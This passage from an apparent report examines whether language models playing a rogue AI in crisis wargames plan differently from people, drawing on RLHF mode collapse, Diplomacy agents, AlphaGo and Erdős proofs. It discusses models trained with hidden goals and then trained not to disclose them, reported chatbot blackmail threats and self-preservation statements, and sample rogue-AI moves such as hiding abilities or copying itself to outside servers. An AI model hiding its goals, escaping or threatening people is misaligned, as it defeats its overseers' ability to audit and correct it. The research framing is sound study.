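Their more serious objection is that answers to unrelated questions make a weak baseline for measuring similarity, because any two sensible answers to the same question will share a subject and much of their vocabulary. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence remains against this stricter baseline.

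The original study also has no human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of people might make the comparison nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

The same problem would arise in a crisis game. If one AI player bribed an engineer and another sued for its freedom, their plans could still score as similar because they mention the same company, data centres and safety team. An organiser would learn more by reading the plans and counting the distinct strategies.

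### How training narrows a model

This narrowing of a model's outputs to a few favoured answers is usually called mode collapse. *PRISM* (2026) explains that repeated samples keep returning to the same lines of thought, which makes rare but better answers harder to find.

RLHF can cause it even when everything works as intended. A model that chases reward, meaning predicted human ratings, without limit may settle on odd answers that exploit the errors of the reward model that makes the predictions. Training therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of the theory of deep learning, describes the standard form, which maximises

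average reward − β × distance from the starting model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and then average over the answers the new model gives. β sets the price of drifting, and it has nothing to do with the exponent β in the earlier example of an AI that calls a newspaper. The best solution is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

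where ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose a model in the AI role has four possible opening moves. The reward model gives a reward of 1 to cooperating and 0 to everything else, and β is 0.5. The cooperative move's weight is multiplied by exp(2), about 7.39, and the other moves' weights by exp(0), which is 1.

| Opening move | Old probability | After multiplying | New probability |
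| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate with the developers | 40% | 2.96 | 83% |
| Bargain for more freedom | 30% | 0.30 | 8% |
| Hide its abilities | 20% | 0.20 | 6% |
| Copy itself to outside servers | 10% | 0.10 | 3% |

The penalty stops the model from cooperating every time. Always cooperating would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.46, for a total of 0.54. Leaving the model unchanged would earn 0.40 with no penalty. The mixture in the table earns 0.83 with a penalty of 0.20, for a total of 0.63, the highest of the three.

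The chance that five runs would all open with cooperation was about 1% before training and is about 40% after it. An organiser would need about 25 runs to have an even chance of seeing the AI copy itself once. If all five runs open with cooperation, the organiser might also conclude that a real AI would very probably cooperate, but the runs show only what this model favours.

The example simplifies a lot. Developers mostly don't train models on crisis games, so the effect of rewarding cooperative answers in ordinary conversations would have to carry over to them. A crisis plan also involves many choices, and small variations in each could add up to different games.

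Repeated training makes the effect stronger. In theory, training in several rounds and measuring the penalty from the latest model each time has the same result as dividing β by the number of rounds, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A second round would raise cooperation from 83% to about 97%.

The formula never gives a possible move zero probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues from this that such a penalty prevents complete collapse. But a real model may not be able to reach the ideal result the formula describes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small and the model can't represent the ideal mixture, training pushes it towards a few answers or even one. Rare moves would then hardly ever appear in a game, even though the formula gives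 them some probability.

### Why one answer gets the higher reward

In the example, the reward model preferred cooperation for a reason, but it may also favour one answer over others that are just as good. Jiang and colleagues found some evidence of this. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compare 500 pairs, and the raters often disagreed. Reward models, and language models prompted to act as judges, followed the average human rating less closely among answers that people rated about equally good, and also where people disagreed.

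Part of that drop is expected, since a correlation usually weakens when the scores being compared lie close together. The drop still matters for training, because if a reward model happens to give two equally good answers different scores, the formula will produce a lasting preference for the higher-scoring one.

The human ratings could also be biased towards familiar text, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verbalized Sampling*. In 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct, the raters tended to call the more typical answer more helpful. An answer counted as more typical if it was more probable according to a base model, which has been through pretraining but not RLHF. Some of this preference may not be bias, since the typical answers may also have been clearer.

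Zhang and colleagues add the preference to the reward as α times the logarithm of the base model's probability. The formula then raises each old probability to the power 1 + α/β. If the four opening moves are equally good and α and β are both 0.5, the power is 2, and the shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% become about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. The most common move gains share only because it was already common.

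A tendency to give typical answers counts against the claim that a model brings non-human thinking to the AI role. Models learn what is typical from text that people wrote, so this tendency would push them towards the stock version of a rogue AI.

### Ideas and business strategy

Some studies compare models with people, mostly on creative tasks. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compares the answers that people and many language models gave on creativity tests. The models' answers varied much less as a group, even after the researchers allowed for similarities between related models. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, also find that new product ideas from separate sessions with a model tend to be less diverse than those from separate people. These studies partly fill the gap that Schaeffer and colleagues complain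 about, though for different tasks.

More randomness doesn't seem to close the gap in variety between models and people. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), models simulated a group of human writers. The best simulation, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of the writers who worked without AI. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less probable words more often, increased variety only up to a point. The simulations came close to human variety only when their writing became less fluent.

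The nearest evidence on strategy comes from business. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, had models choose between two strategies in each of seven common dilemmas. The models mostly preferred standing out over competing on price, using technology to help workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term, whatever company the prompt described. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the team tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations. Rewording the prompts often made little difference.

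A model with such a habit might play a patient, cooperative AI regardless of its role card. But neither account mentions a human comparison group, and executives might also say they prefer the long term. The dilemmas also had no opponent. In the crisis games described so far, models changed their behaviour a good deal when the scenario or the scoring changed, so they may be less uniform in these games than in their business advice.

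Whether swapping models helps is also uncertain. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from different providers proposed similar solutions to creative briefs, most of them digital or technological. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each question came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would have been about 22 if the models had been completely interchangeable. It would have been one if each model's answers had been similar only to its own other answers.

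The result of Payne's nuclear tournament is more hopeful, since its three models behaved quite differently. This may be because small differences grow when each move affects the next, or because differences are easier to see in choices from a list of 30 actions than in cosine similarity. The two results can also both be right, because swapping one of Payne's models for another would have changed the style of play without producing a concession.

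Updating a model could change its answers more than expected. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of AI agents that shop for people, notes evidence that the agents concentrate on a few products and that a model update can substantially change which ones. An organiser who tested a model in spring might find that an updated version favoured a different plan when the exercise ran in autumn.

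### Ways to restore variety

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which asks a model for several answers at once. The prompt might request five stories about a bear instead of one, each with a probability, and can specify that every probability be below 0.10. They argue that a model whose answers have narrowed gives its most likely answer when asked for one, but when asked for a distribution, its most likely response is a list that resembles the variety it learned in pretraining. Asked repeatedly to name an American state, a model kept giving California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for all the states, the averages over ten trials were close to how often the states appear in a large body of training text.

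In creative writing, the method increased diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times over a direct prompt and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Larger models benefited more than smaller ones. The researchers report no loss in commonsense reasoning or safety.

Later tests are less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of them within 100 attempts when asked plainly and 87% with Verbalized Sampling, while the small Llama 8B did slightly better with Verbalized Sampling. *Creative Priming* (2026) confirms that the method produces varied text but finds that quality falls. An automated judge scored GPT-5.4 at 89.7 with a direct prompt and 85.2 with Verbalized Sampling, and GPT-5-nano at 90.6 and 83.2. Results improved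 when a separately trained model first wrote varied creative prompts and the researchers then applied Verbalized Sampling to each.

Lower quality could matter a lot in the AI role. The other players learn little from a rare plan that falls apart on the second turn, except perhaps that unusual plans are easy to beat. An organiser who asks a model for a list of plans and rolls dice to choose one, as suggested earlier, should discard the incoherent plans first. The dice are needed because models are bad at choosing at random. In one example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the proportions the researchers wanted.

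Using a base model avoids the narrowing caused by RLHF. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that base models give more diverse answers. But a base model continues a text and isn't trained to follow instructions, so it might drift out of the AI role or start writing the other players' lines. As a compromise, *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) puts some of the original layers back into the finished model. This restored some variety on questions with many right answers, and adding Verbalized Sampling restored more. The method requires access to the model's weights, however, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their leading systems.

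Varied role cards are easier to try, but the evidence for them is mixed. In one comparison in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), human product ideas had a similarity score of 0.609, where lower means more varied. Ideas produced with a model scored 0.763 when the prompt asked for multiple solutions and 0.817 when it also assigned a random persona, so the random personas made the ideas more alike. Assigning an expert persona didn't help either, with a score of 0.778.

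Schaeffer and colleagues had better results with a persona that specified the kind of answer they wanted. When they told models to act as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the team didn't check whether the metaphors were good. For the AI role, this suggests describing how the AI should differ from the usual rogue AI instead of giving it a random name and biography.

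These remedies may increase variety without making the model's play less human. A base model's range comes mostly from what people have written, so a method that recovers it brings back more of the human range. That should help an organiser who wants players to meet many plausible rogue AIs, but it doesn't support giving a model the AI role on the grounds that it thinks differently from people.

### Narrow players can still be non-human

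A narrow range of answers also doesn't prove that a player is human-like. Suppose one human role-player in a hundred would have the AI give away all its money on the first turn. Training that gave this move a reward of 4 and the others 0, with β still at 0.5, would raise its probability from 1% to about 97%. The model would then be extremely repetitive and very unlike people. The difference, though large, would be in how often it chose the move, because some people already choose it.

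Conversely, a model could produce a hundred different plans, all of which people had already tried. A model's answers can also be both varied and strange, as with the model whose questionnaire answers fell almost entirely outside the human range.

Studies of homogeneity mostly measure how similar answers are, so they can't show whether people would have given the same ones. The river metaphor, for example, is a narrow answer but a thoroughly human one. An organiser who learns that a model favours one plan can judge how much the games will vary, but not whether a human role-player would have thought of that plan.

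How much repetition matters also depends on how the exercise works. A group that plays once sees only one plan, and one human facilitator who plays the AI in forty games probably favours certain plans too. Repetition becomes a problem when groups compare their games, when players return for a second game, or when an analyst counts how often the AI did something across forty games and treats the results as forty independent opinions.

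## Systems that found moves people did not play

Board games offer the clearest cases of machines making moves that people don't make. Players have recorded their games for a long time, so an unfamiliar move is easy to spot, and the rules determine whether it worked.

On 10 March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, played its second game of Go against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. On move 37 it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, further out than players had learned to play in that situation. AlphaGo's play surprised the expert commentators, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). AlphaGo won the game and later the match, four games to one. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version, as saying that no experienced human player would ever have chosen move 37.

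DeepMind put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol at 1 in 10,000, in a statement that History of Information reproduces. AlphaGo calculated the figure, so it is a program's estimate of what people would play, not a count from actual games. DeepMind gave the same odds for move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee played himself and which won him that game, so long odds don't show that people can't find a move.

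The way AlphaGo learned to value move 37 is better evidence. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo used one neural network to select moves and another to predict the winner. It first studied thousands of games between experts, then played thousands more against versions of itself. The expert games could only have taught it that people avoid such a move. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that it must have learned the move's value during self-play, where only winning counts. Luck also played a part, since another AlphaGo with the same training might never have tried such moves.

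### Diplomacy without human games

The board game Diplomacy is closer to a crisis game than Go is, because Go has two players and one winner, while a crisis game has several players who need each other's help. In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power and compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever holds 18 wins. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can attack, hold its ground or support another unit, including another player's. Researchers often use the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and have to signal through their moves.

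Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without data from human games. One network generates combinations of orders, and another estimates how good the resulting position would be. On each turn, DORA takes a limited set of these combinations for every player and looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone. It plays its part of that equilibrium, and both networks learn from the result.

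A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so the first network may never suggest a good one. In one position, France looks safe against all but two combinations of Austrian orders, and a random guess would hit one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore looks for new moves by taking combinations that already look good, changing the orders of a few neighbouring units, and keeping a variant that does better. These local changes made DORA much stronger, while fully random combinations helped only a little.

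In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 78% after a statistical correction for luck. A program that the researchers trained only to exploit DORA beat it about 90% of the time, which shows that it still had weaknesses the human players didn't find.

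The results were different in the seven-player game, where one copy of an agent played against six copies of another, so a player as good as its opponents would score about 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games and looks one move ahead.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
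| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human games, then improved by self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human games, then improved by self-play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA played very well among copies of itself and slightly below average among players who had learned from people. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to coordination. If two players want to attack a third, one has to attack and the other has to support exactly that attack. Either player can take either role, as long as they settle on the same plan. DORA's copies had settled on different conventions from human players, so a lone DORA kept supporting attacks that nobody was making. The two DORAs in the table were trained with the same method and still could not work with each other.

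DORA's results are good evidence that self-play can produce a style very different from that of people. They are less direct evidence that it found new moves, because nobody listed orders that DORA gave and people never had. When only one DORA was in the game, its unfamiliar style gave it no advantage. An AI player that needs human allies, as rogue AIs in crisis games usually do, could have the same problem.

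### A dial between human and foreign play

The follow-up work let researchers choose how foreign an agent should be. A method called piKL first trains a network to imitate human games. The agent then looks for the moves that maximise

expected score − λ × distance from human play.

The penalty works as it does in RLHF, with λ in place of β and human play in place of the starting model. Each move's probability is therefore its probability in human play multiplied by exp(expected score / λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

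Suppose people choose a move once in 10,000 games, as AlphaGo estimated for move 37, and that move earns one percentage point more than the one they nearly always choose.

| λ | Multiplier for the rare move | How often the agent plays it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.011% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.027% |
| 0.001 | 22,026 | 69% |

The parameter λ controls how closely a system imitates people. An infinite λ gives pure imitation, and a λ of zero ignores people altogether. The setting therefore determines whether a small advantage has no visible effect on the choice of move or decides it.

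*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) compared agents in no-press Diplomacy, which is played without negotiation. An agent that only imitated people predicted human moves well but played weakly. Agents that searched with no penalty for departing from human play were strong but matched people poorly. With a small penalty (λ = 0.001), the agent scored about 5% higher than the unpenalised searchers and predicted human moves about 6% better. With a larger penalty (λ = 0.1), it predicted human moves as well as the imitator did while scoring much higher. Some attention to human habits therefore made the agent stronger, presumably because its opponents had those habits.

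*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added self-play and introduced an agent called Diplodocus. Its training assumes a mixed population, in which some players stay close to human habits and others mostly try to maximize their score. When Diplodocus plays, it uses a very low λ, the weight that keeps its moves close to human play. It plans for opponents who play like humans, but departs from human habits when doing so improves its expected score.

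In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one agent and six humans, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus came first and third, averaging scores of 27% and 26%. DORA came 32nd with 13%, slightly below an equal share, so it struggled against real people as well as human-like programs. The error margins are wide, and the researchers don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and all three picked a version of it as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

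The paper also tracked how well each agent's top move matched what people had done. For DORA, and for an agent that began with human imitation and then trained freely, the match got worse as training went on. Starting from human data doesn't keep a system's play human if later training rewards only results. This gives some support to the argument that language models bring non-human strategy, since they also start from imitation and then train on tasks.

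Organisers who want a non-human style of play may get a weaker opponent, though. DORA, the most foreign agent in the tournament, played only moderately well, while Diplodocus, the best, had learned what people usually do. A rogue system that people might have to contain will probably have learned from human text, which would make it more like Diplodocus than DORA. An organiser who wants that kind of opponent needs a player that understands people but isn't bound by their habits.

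### Teaching chess champions something new

Both Diplomacy papers measure overall distance from human play. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tried to identify particular chess ideas that people didn't have. It studied AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, which learned chess by playing itself, with no human games. The researchers searched its network for "concepts", meaning patterns in its internal numbers that went with preferring one line of play over another.

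They then filtered the concepts for teachability and novelty. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of the program, after training on example positions, chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions that used the same idea. This test would remove patterns that were merely odd. To remove concepts that people already used, the novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with games by strong human players and kept the concepts that belonged more to AlphaZero's games.

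The surviving concepts became chess puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved some puzzles, studied others with AlphaZero's analysis, and then solved new ones. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

The human study provides limited evidence. A move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so a grandmaster who preferred a different good move got no credit, and one grandmaster did reject a move that AlphaZero had chosen. There was also no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from warming up or from learning what sort of move the program tends to choose. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the study preliminary and small in the version published in a peer-reviewed journal.

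The design is still the best working test of non-human knowledge described so far. It compares the machine with a record of what people have done, checks that the new idea is useful, and shows that a person can learn it. The Taiwan wargame did only the last of these. The human council liked some of GPT-4's proposals, but nobody had checked whether people in the same role usually come up with them.

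The result also suggests that people can understand some non-human strategies. Within one session, the champions were apparently using ideas that had been missing from human chess. If a language model found a new strategy in the AI role, a human role-player could probably copy it in the next exercise.

### Language models and open mathematics

None of these programs could play a crisis game, because they contain no information about anything beyond their own board games. Language models can play one, and the question is whether training has enabled them to go beyond their human sources in any subject. Mathematics is the best subject to examine, because it is one of those in which models train on checkable tasks.

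An early claim of this kind proved wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, did not know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". An outsider could easily have made the same mistake, because a model trained on a large body of literature can give answers that look new to people who have read less of it.

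*FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark by the research institute Epoch AI, guards against this by using problems with no known solution. Bloom chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty, all of them open in August 2026. A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

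In further attempts with bigger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. One was Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different groups of members have the same sum. Doubling from 1 gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

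Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) described AI breakthroughs on Erdős problems at the start of September as "real but still fairly uncommon". They became more common within weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from one source or another, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

It is still unclear how far this shows a difference in repertoire. The Lean check makes errors in the accepted proofs very unlikely, provided that the formal statement matches the original question, and Epoch AI was still seeking more expert review of some statements when it announced the benchmark. Lean doesn't check whether an idea is new. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions often rearrange known techniques, that a small change people had missed can solve a famous problem, and that mathematicians have not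 yet properly digested Astra's proofs. But nobody had published a solution to these problems before, and no wargame study offers comparable evidence that a model's moves are new.

The cause of the gain is also partly a guess. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a plausible source, but outsiders can't separate its effect from that of a larger model trained on more text.

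### Would this carry over to a crisis game?

Skills from mathematics might transfer to crisis games because the same model would do both jobs. If an organiser puts Astra, which disproved Erdős's conjecture, in the AI role, its habit of trying many approaches and dropping the ones that fail might also help it plan an escape. Parts of a rogue-AI story also have clear tests of success, such as whether code runs or a stolen password opens an account. If training has given a model moves that people lack, they are most likely to appear in these technical parts of the game.

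Strong models may repeat themselves less on hard problems than when they write metaphors about time, which is also somewhat encouraging. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, and on a first look the six disproofs seem to use three distinct arguments. Its four proofs of problem 126 also seem to use three.

Astra had help from Lean, a proof checker, while it worked as well as in training. In the official run, 66 of its 68 attempts ended without an accepted proof. Lean can detect gaps in an argument, so a model can keep trying until the money runs out. Without Lean, Astra might have submitted 66 convincing arguments that don't work along with two that do. A crisis plan gets no such feedback. Astra's two successes also took 15 and 16 hours, while a turn in the AI Futures exercise takes half an hour.

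An organiser could try to build a checker by turning the whole game into software with fixed rules. An agent could then practise millions of times and would surely find moves that the designers never considered, but many of them would work only because of the game's rules. In Payne's nuclear game, an agent with enough practice would have learned exactly how the scoring rewards escalation, and the other players would have learned nothing about nuclear war from that. Fixed rules with several players would also bring back DORA's problem, since the agent would learn to coordinate with its own copies.

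### When a person decides what works

Most crisis games therefore rely on an adjudicator, the facilitator or umpire who rules on whether a plan succeeds. AlphaGo's Move 37 went against conventional teaching, but it didn't need such a ruling. An umpire asked on the spot whether it strengthened AlphaGo's position might well have said no. In a crisis game that ruling would have been final, and nobody would have found out that the move was good.

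Adjudicators can also make the opposite mistake and accept a plan because it sounds clever. Epoch AI uses a proof checker designed for submitters who may try to cheat. It rejects any proof containing "sorry", a placeholder for a missing step in Lean. Crisis plans contain many missing steps, such as "the AI then persuades the engineer". A facilitator has to grant or refuse each one, often in seconds, and a fluent model can make them hard to notice. In the Arctic exercise, the attachés spent time debating a safety zone based on a misreading of a treaty.

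Suppose, for illustration, that unfamiliar plans in the AI role would succeed in reality as rarely as Astra's official attempts did, two times in 68, and that the adjudicator judges 80% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones correctly. Out of 68 plans, the adjudicator would accept 1.6 good ones on average and about 13 bad ones, so only about one accepted plan in nine would really work. Players who lost to an accepted plan would probably have learned to fear something that can't happen. A stricter adjudicator would accept fewer bad plans but would also reject more of the good ones, which were the reason for giving a model the role.

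An adjudicator who accepts only familiar plans has much the same effect as a high λ. The model sees the history of the game, so after two or three rejections it is likely to return to plans that people recognise. The game record would then show an AI that plays rather like a human, and an analyst might attribute this to the model when the adjudicator caused it.

The chess study suggests a partial remedy. The grandmasters could use AlphaZero's ideas after seeing worked examples, so an organiser could require the model to explain an unusual plan step by step, with the assumption behind each step, before the adjudicator rules. Experts in hacking or law could rule on the steps they know about, and dice could settle the rest. This would work best for plans made of checkable steps. It would help less with a strategy that depends entirely on how people react, because the adjudicator would have to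 predict those reactions, and the model's explanation is itself an attempt to persuade. Using a second model as adjudicator would avoid the time pressure, but a model that learned from the same human text may reject the same unfamiliar moves that a human adjudicator would.

Adjudicators can at least write down every move they reject and why. People with more time could review the list after the game for moves that should have worked.

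## Whether the player has goals of its own

Even if a model in the AI role made moves that no human role-player had tried, the goals behind them could come entirely from the role card. The organisers tell the model to be a rogue AI, and it writes what such an AI might do, much as it would write lines for a pirate. If that is all that is happening, the model has no goals of its own that could differ from a human player's.

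*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a theory behind this objection. A developer puts a hidden text before each conversation with a chatbot, introducing a friendly assistant and usually including some sample dialogue. The model continues the text with what is most likely given its training data, so it writes what that assistant would say. Every later message adds to the description of the character and can change it. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported that it had threatened blackmail and declared its love. Shanahan and colleagues attribute such episodes to stories in the training data, where the rejected lover and the AI that attacks people to save itself are both stock characters. A conversation with the right cues can bring out either.

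"Role-Play with Large Language Models" describes a chatbot's behavior as "role-play all the way down". It separates the characters a chatbot plays from the simulator, which is the model together with the procedure that draws words from it. A character can have goals in the sense that Hamlet has them, but the simulator has no goals and no hidden true self for a clever user to expose.

### Secret plans

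The game of twenty questions is relevant to whether a language model in a crisis game has goals of its own. A person playing it picks an object and keeps it in mind until the end, but a chatbot that agrees to think of an object may not have chosen one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object.

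A model in the AI role may make up its secret plan after the fact. Suppose it cooperates for three turns and attacks on the fourth. If the facilitator then asks about its plan, it will describe one that explains all four moves, but this doesn't show that it had the plan on the first turn. This weakens an exercise about deception, because the other players are supposed to watch for signs of a hidden plan when there may not have been one.

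Shanahan and colleagues note that the problem is easy to overcome, for instance by letting the chatbot record its object in private notes. Similarly, an organiser could have the model write down its goal and plan before the first turn, much as Wolfe suggested after the Arctic exercise, and include the note in every later prompt. Shanahan and colleagues also expect a model that is making something up to give widely varying answers when asked the same question repeatedly. To check for this, an organiser could return to the third turn, for example, ask ten times what the AI intends, and see whether the answers agree.

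Even if a language model has no goals of its own, the character it plays can be less human than one played by a person. Shanahan and colleagues ask what a chatbot role-playing a wish to survive would try to save. It might be the servers, the process that runs all its current conversations, one conversation, or a saved record from which a later conversation could resume. A human player who pictures the AI as having one body may never consider some of these. A model that has read a great deal about how chatbots work could pick any of them. So even if the objection is right, it rules out only a difference in goals, and the model and the human could still differ in the options they consider.

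### Preferences from training

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. They say it is unclear how well their account holds after reinforcement learning, which may start to blur the line between simulator and character. They also cite an experiment in which some forms of RLHF made chatbots more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. They still do not take that desire literally, which seems reasonable, because rewarding certain answers could change the character a model plays without giving the model a wish to survive.

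The opposing view is that training gives a model preferences that persist whatever character it plays. Reinforcement learning covers a huge number of different tasks, so it should favor tendencies that help in nearly all of them, such as finishing the job or satisfying whoever checks it. Payne offers this kind of explanation for GPT-5.2's restraint in the nuclear games.

If a model only plays characters, its goals should change with its role card, whereas if training has given it preferences, some of them should persist whatever the card says. The crisis games described so far mostly favour the first prediction, since models usually pursued whatever their cards and scoring implied. The DeepSeek player's drift towards openness in the simulated race between AI companies is a possible but doubtful exception.

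The practical issue for an organiser is how far a model's trained tendencies persist when a role card asks for something else. The organiser doesn't have to settle whether the model has a true self, because a model that played the same character under every prompt would affect a game just as it would if the goals were its own.

### Training a goal in on purpose

Researchers can deliberately give a model an odd goal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, for people who investigate models to practise on. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty.

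The researchers trained half the versions on 6,000 conversations, of which 3,000 showed the behaviour and the rest were ordinary chat. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations that found the behaviour in a fictitious model called PRISM-4. Many versions then readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to disclose it. Every version still showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

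Training on the documents is the more interesting method because they describe a character instead of demonstrating how to act. When a prompt identifies the model as PRISM-4 without mentioning the behaviour, the model behaves as the documents describe. In effect, the role card is now in the model instead of the prompt. Both sides can cite this result. The goal is no longer in the prompt, which is what the opposing view requires, but the model still pursues it by playing a character, as Shanahan and colleagues would expect.

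The method follows *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks and colleagues in 2025. In that experiment, teams of investigators tried to work out a trained model's hidden objective, and three of the four succeeded, as Sheshadri and colleagues report. Sheshadri and colleagues used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. It questioned each version and then made ten guesses. With conversation alone, a guess was right in 35.5% of runs. Haiku recognised the versions fixated on animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but those that deferred too much to users in only 17. The best additional tool raised overall success to 58%.

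Players in a crisis game might easily miss a hidden goal that was trained into the model, because they also have to deal with each other. But people can already hide goals. In the China game, the person playing the AI drew a goal with dice and hid it from the American labs' safety tests. A trained-in goal might add something when the game moves beyond what any role card covers, because the model would not need a reminder. Someone still has to think of the goal, though, and flattery and secret loyalty are already familiar in people.

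Training a goal into a model can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) measured this damage. A "model organism" is a model trained to show a particular fault so that others can study it. The paper re-examined 80 small models that another team had trained to follow a secret rule in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The models' conversation scored 85.7% of the original model's level. Their written reasoning scored 46.7%, on a scale where 100% means that a judge can't tell it from the original's. One model gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, because it had been trained on single-word answers. Another, from a different collection, repeated itself in ordinary conversation.

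A player with these faults would be useless in the AI role, which consists mostly of talking and planning. The damage is partly avoidable. When Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models on pairs of better and worse answers, instead of only on examples to copy, much of the lost quality came back. They also averaged the trained model with the original:

new model = (1 − *q*) × original + *q* × trained.

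The hidden behaviour is at full strength when *q* is 1 and absent when *q* is 0. Values in between weaken the behaviour but make the model more normal, much as λ traded human play against foreign play in Diplomacy.

The comparison by Wang and colleagues does not show how much the training in the experiment by Marks and colleagues harmed the model. They list that experiment among the studies that reported how reliably the target behaviour appeared but none of the comparison's four other measures, which cover knowledge, conversation and how natural a model's reasoning and internal activity look. They put AuditBench in the same group, although Sheshadri and colleagues say they checked whether their models had become worse at following instructions. Training may also do less damage to models larger than the ones in the car example.

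Neither team tested its models in a crisis game. AuditBench's models answered an investigator's questions, and many of the models Wang and colleagues studied made decisions or answered multiple-choice questions. Neither study shows whether a trained-in goal would last through several turns of bargaining with people who want the opposite.

### The Hugging Face incident

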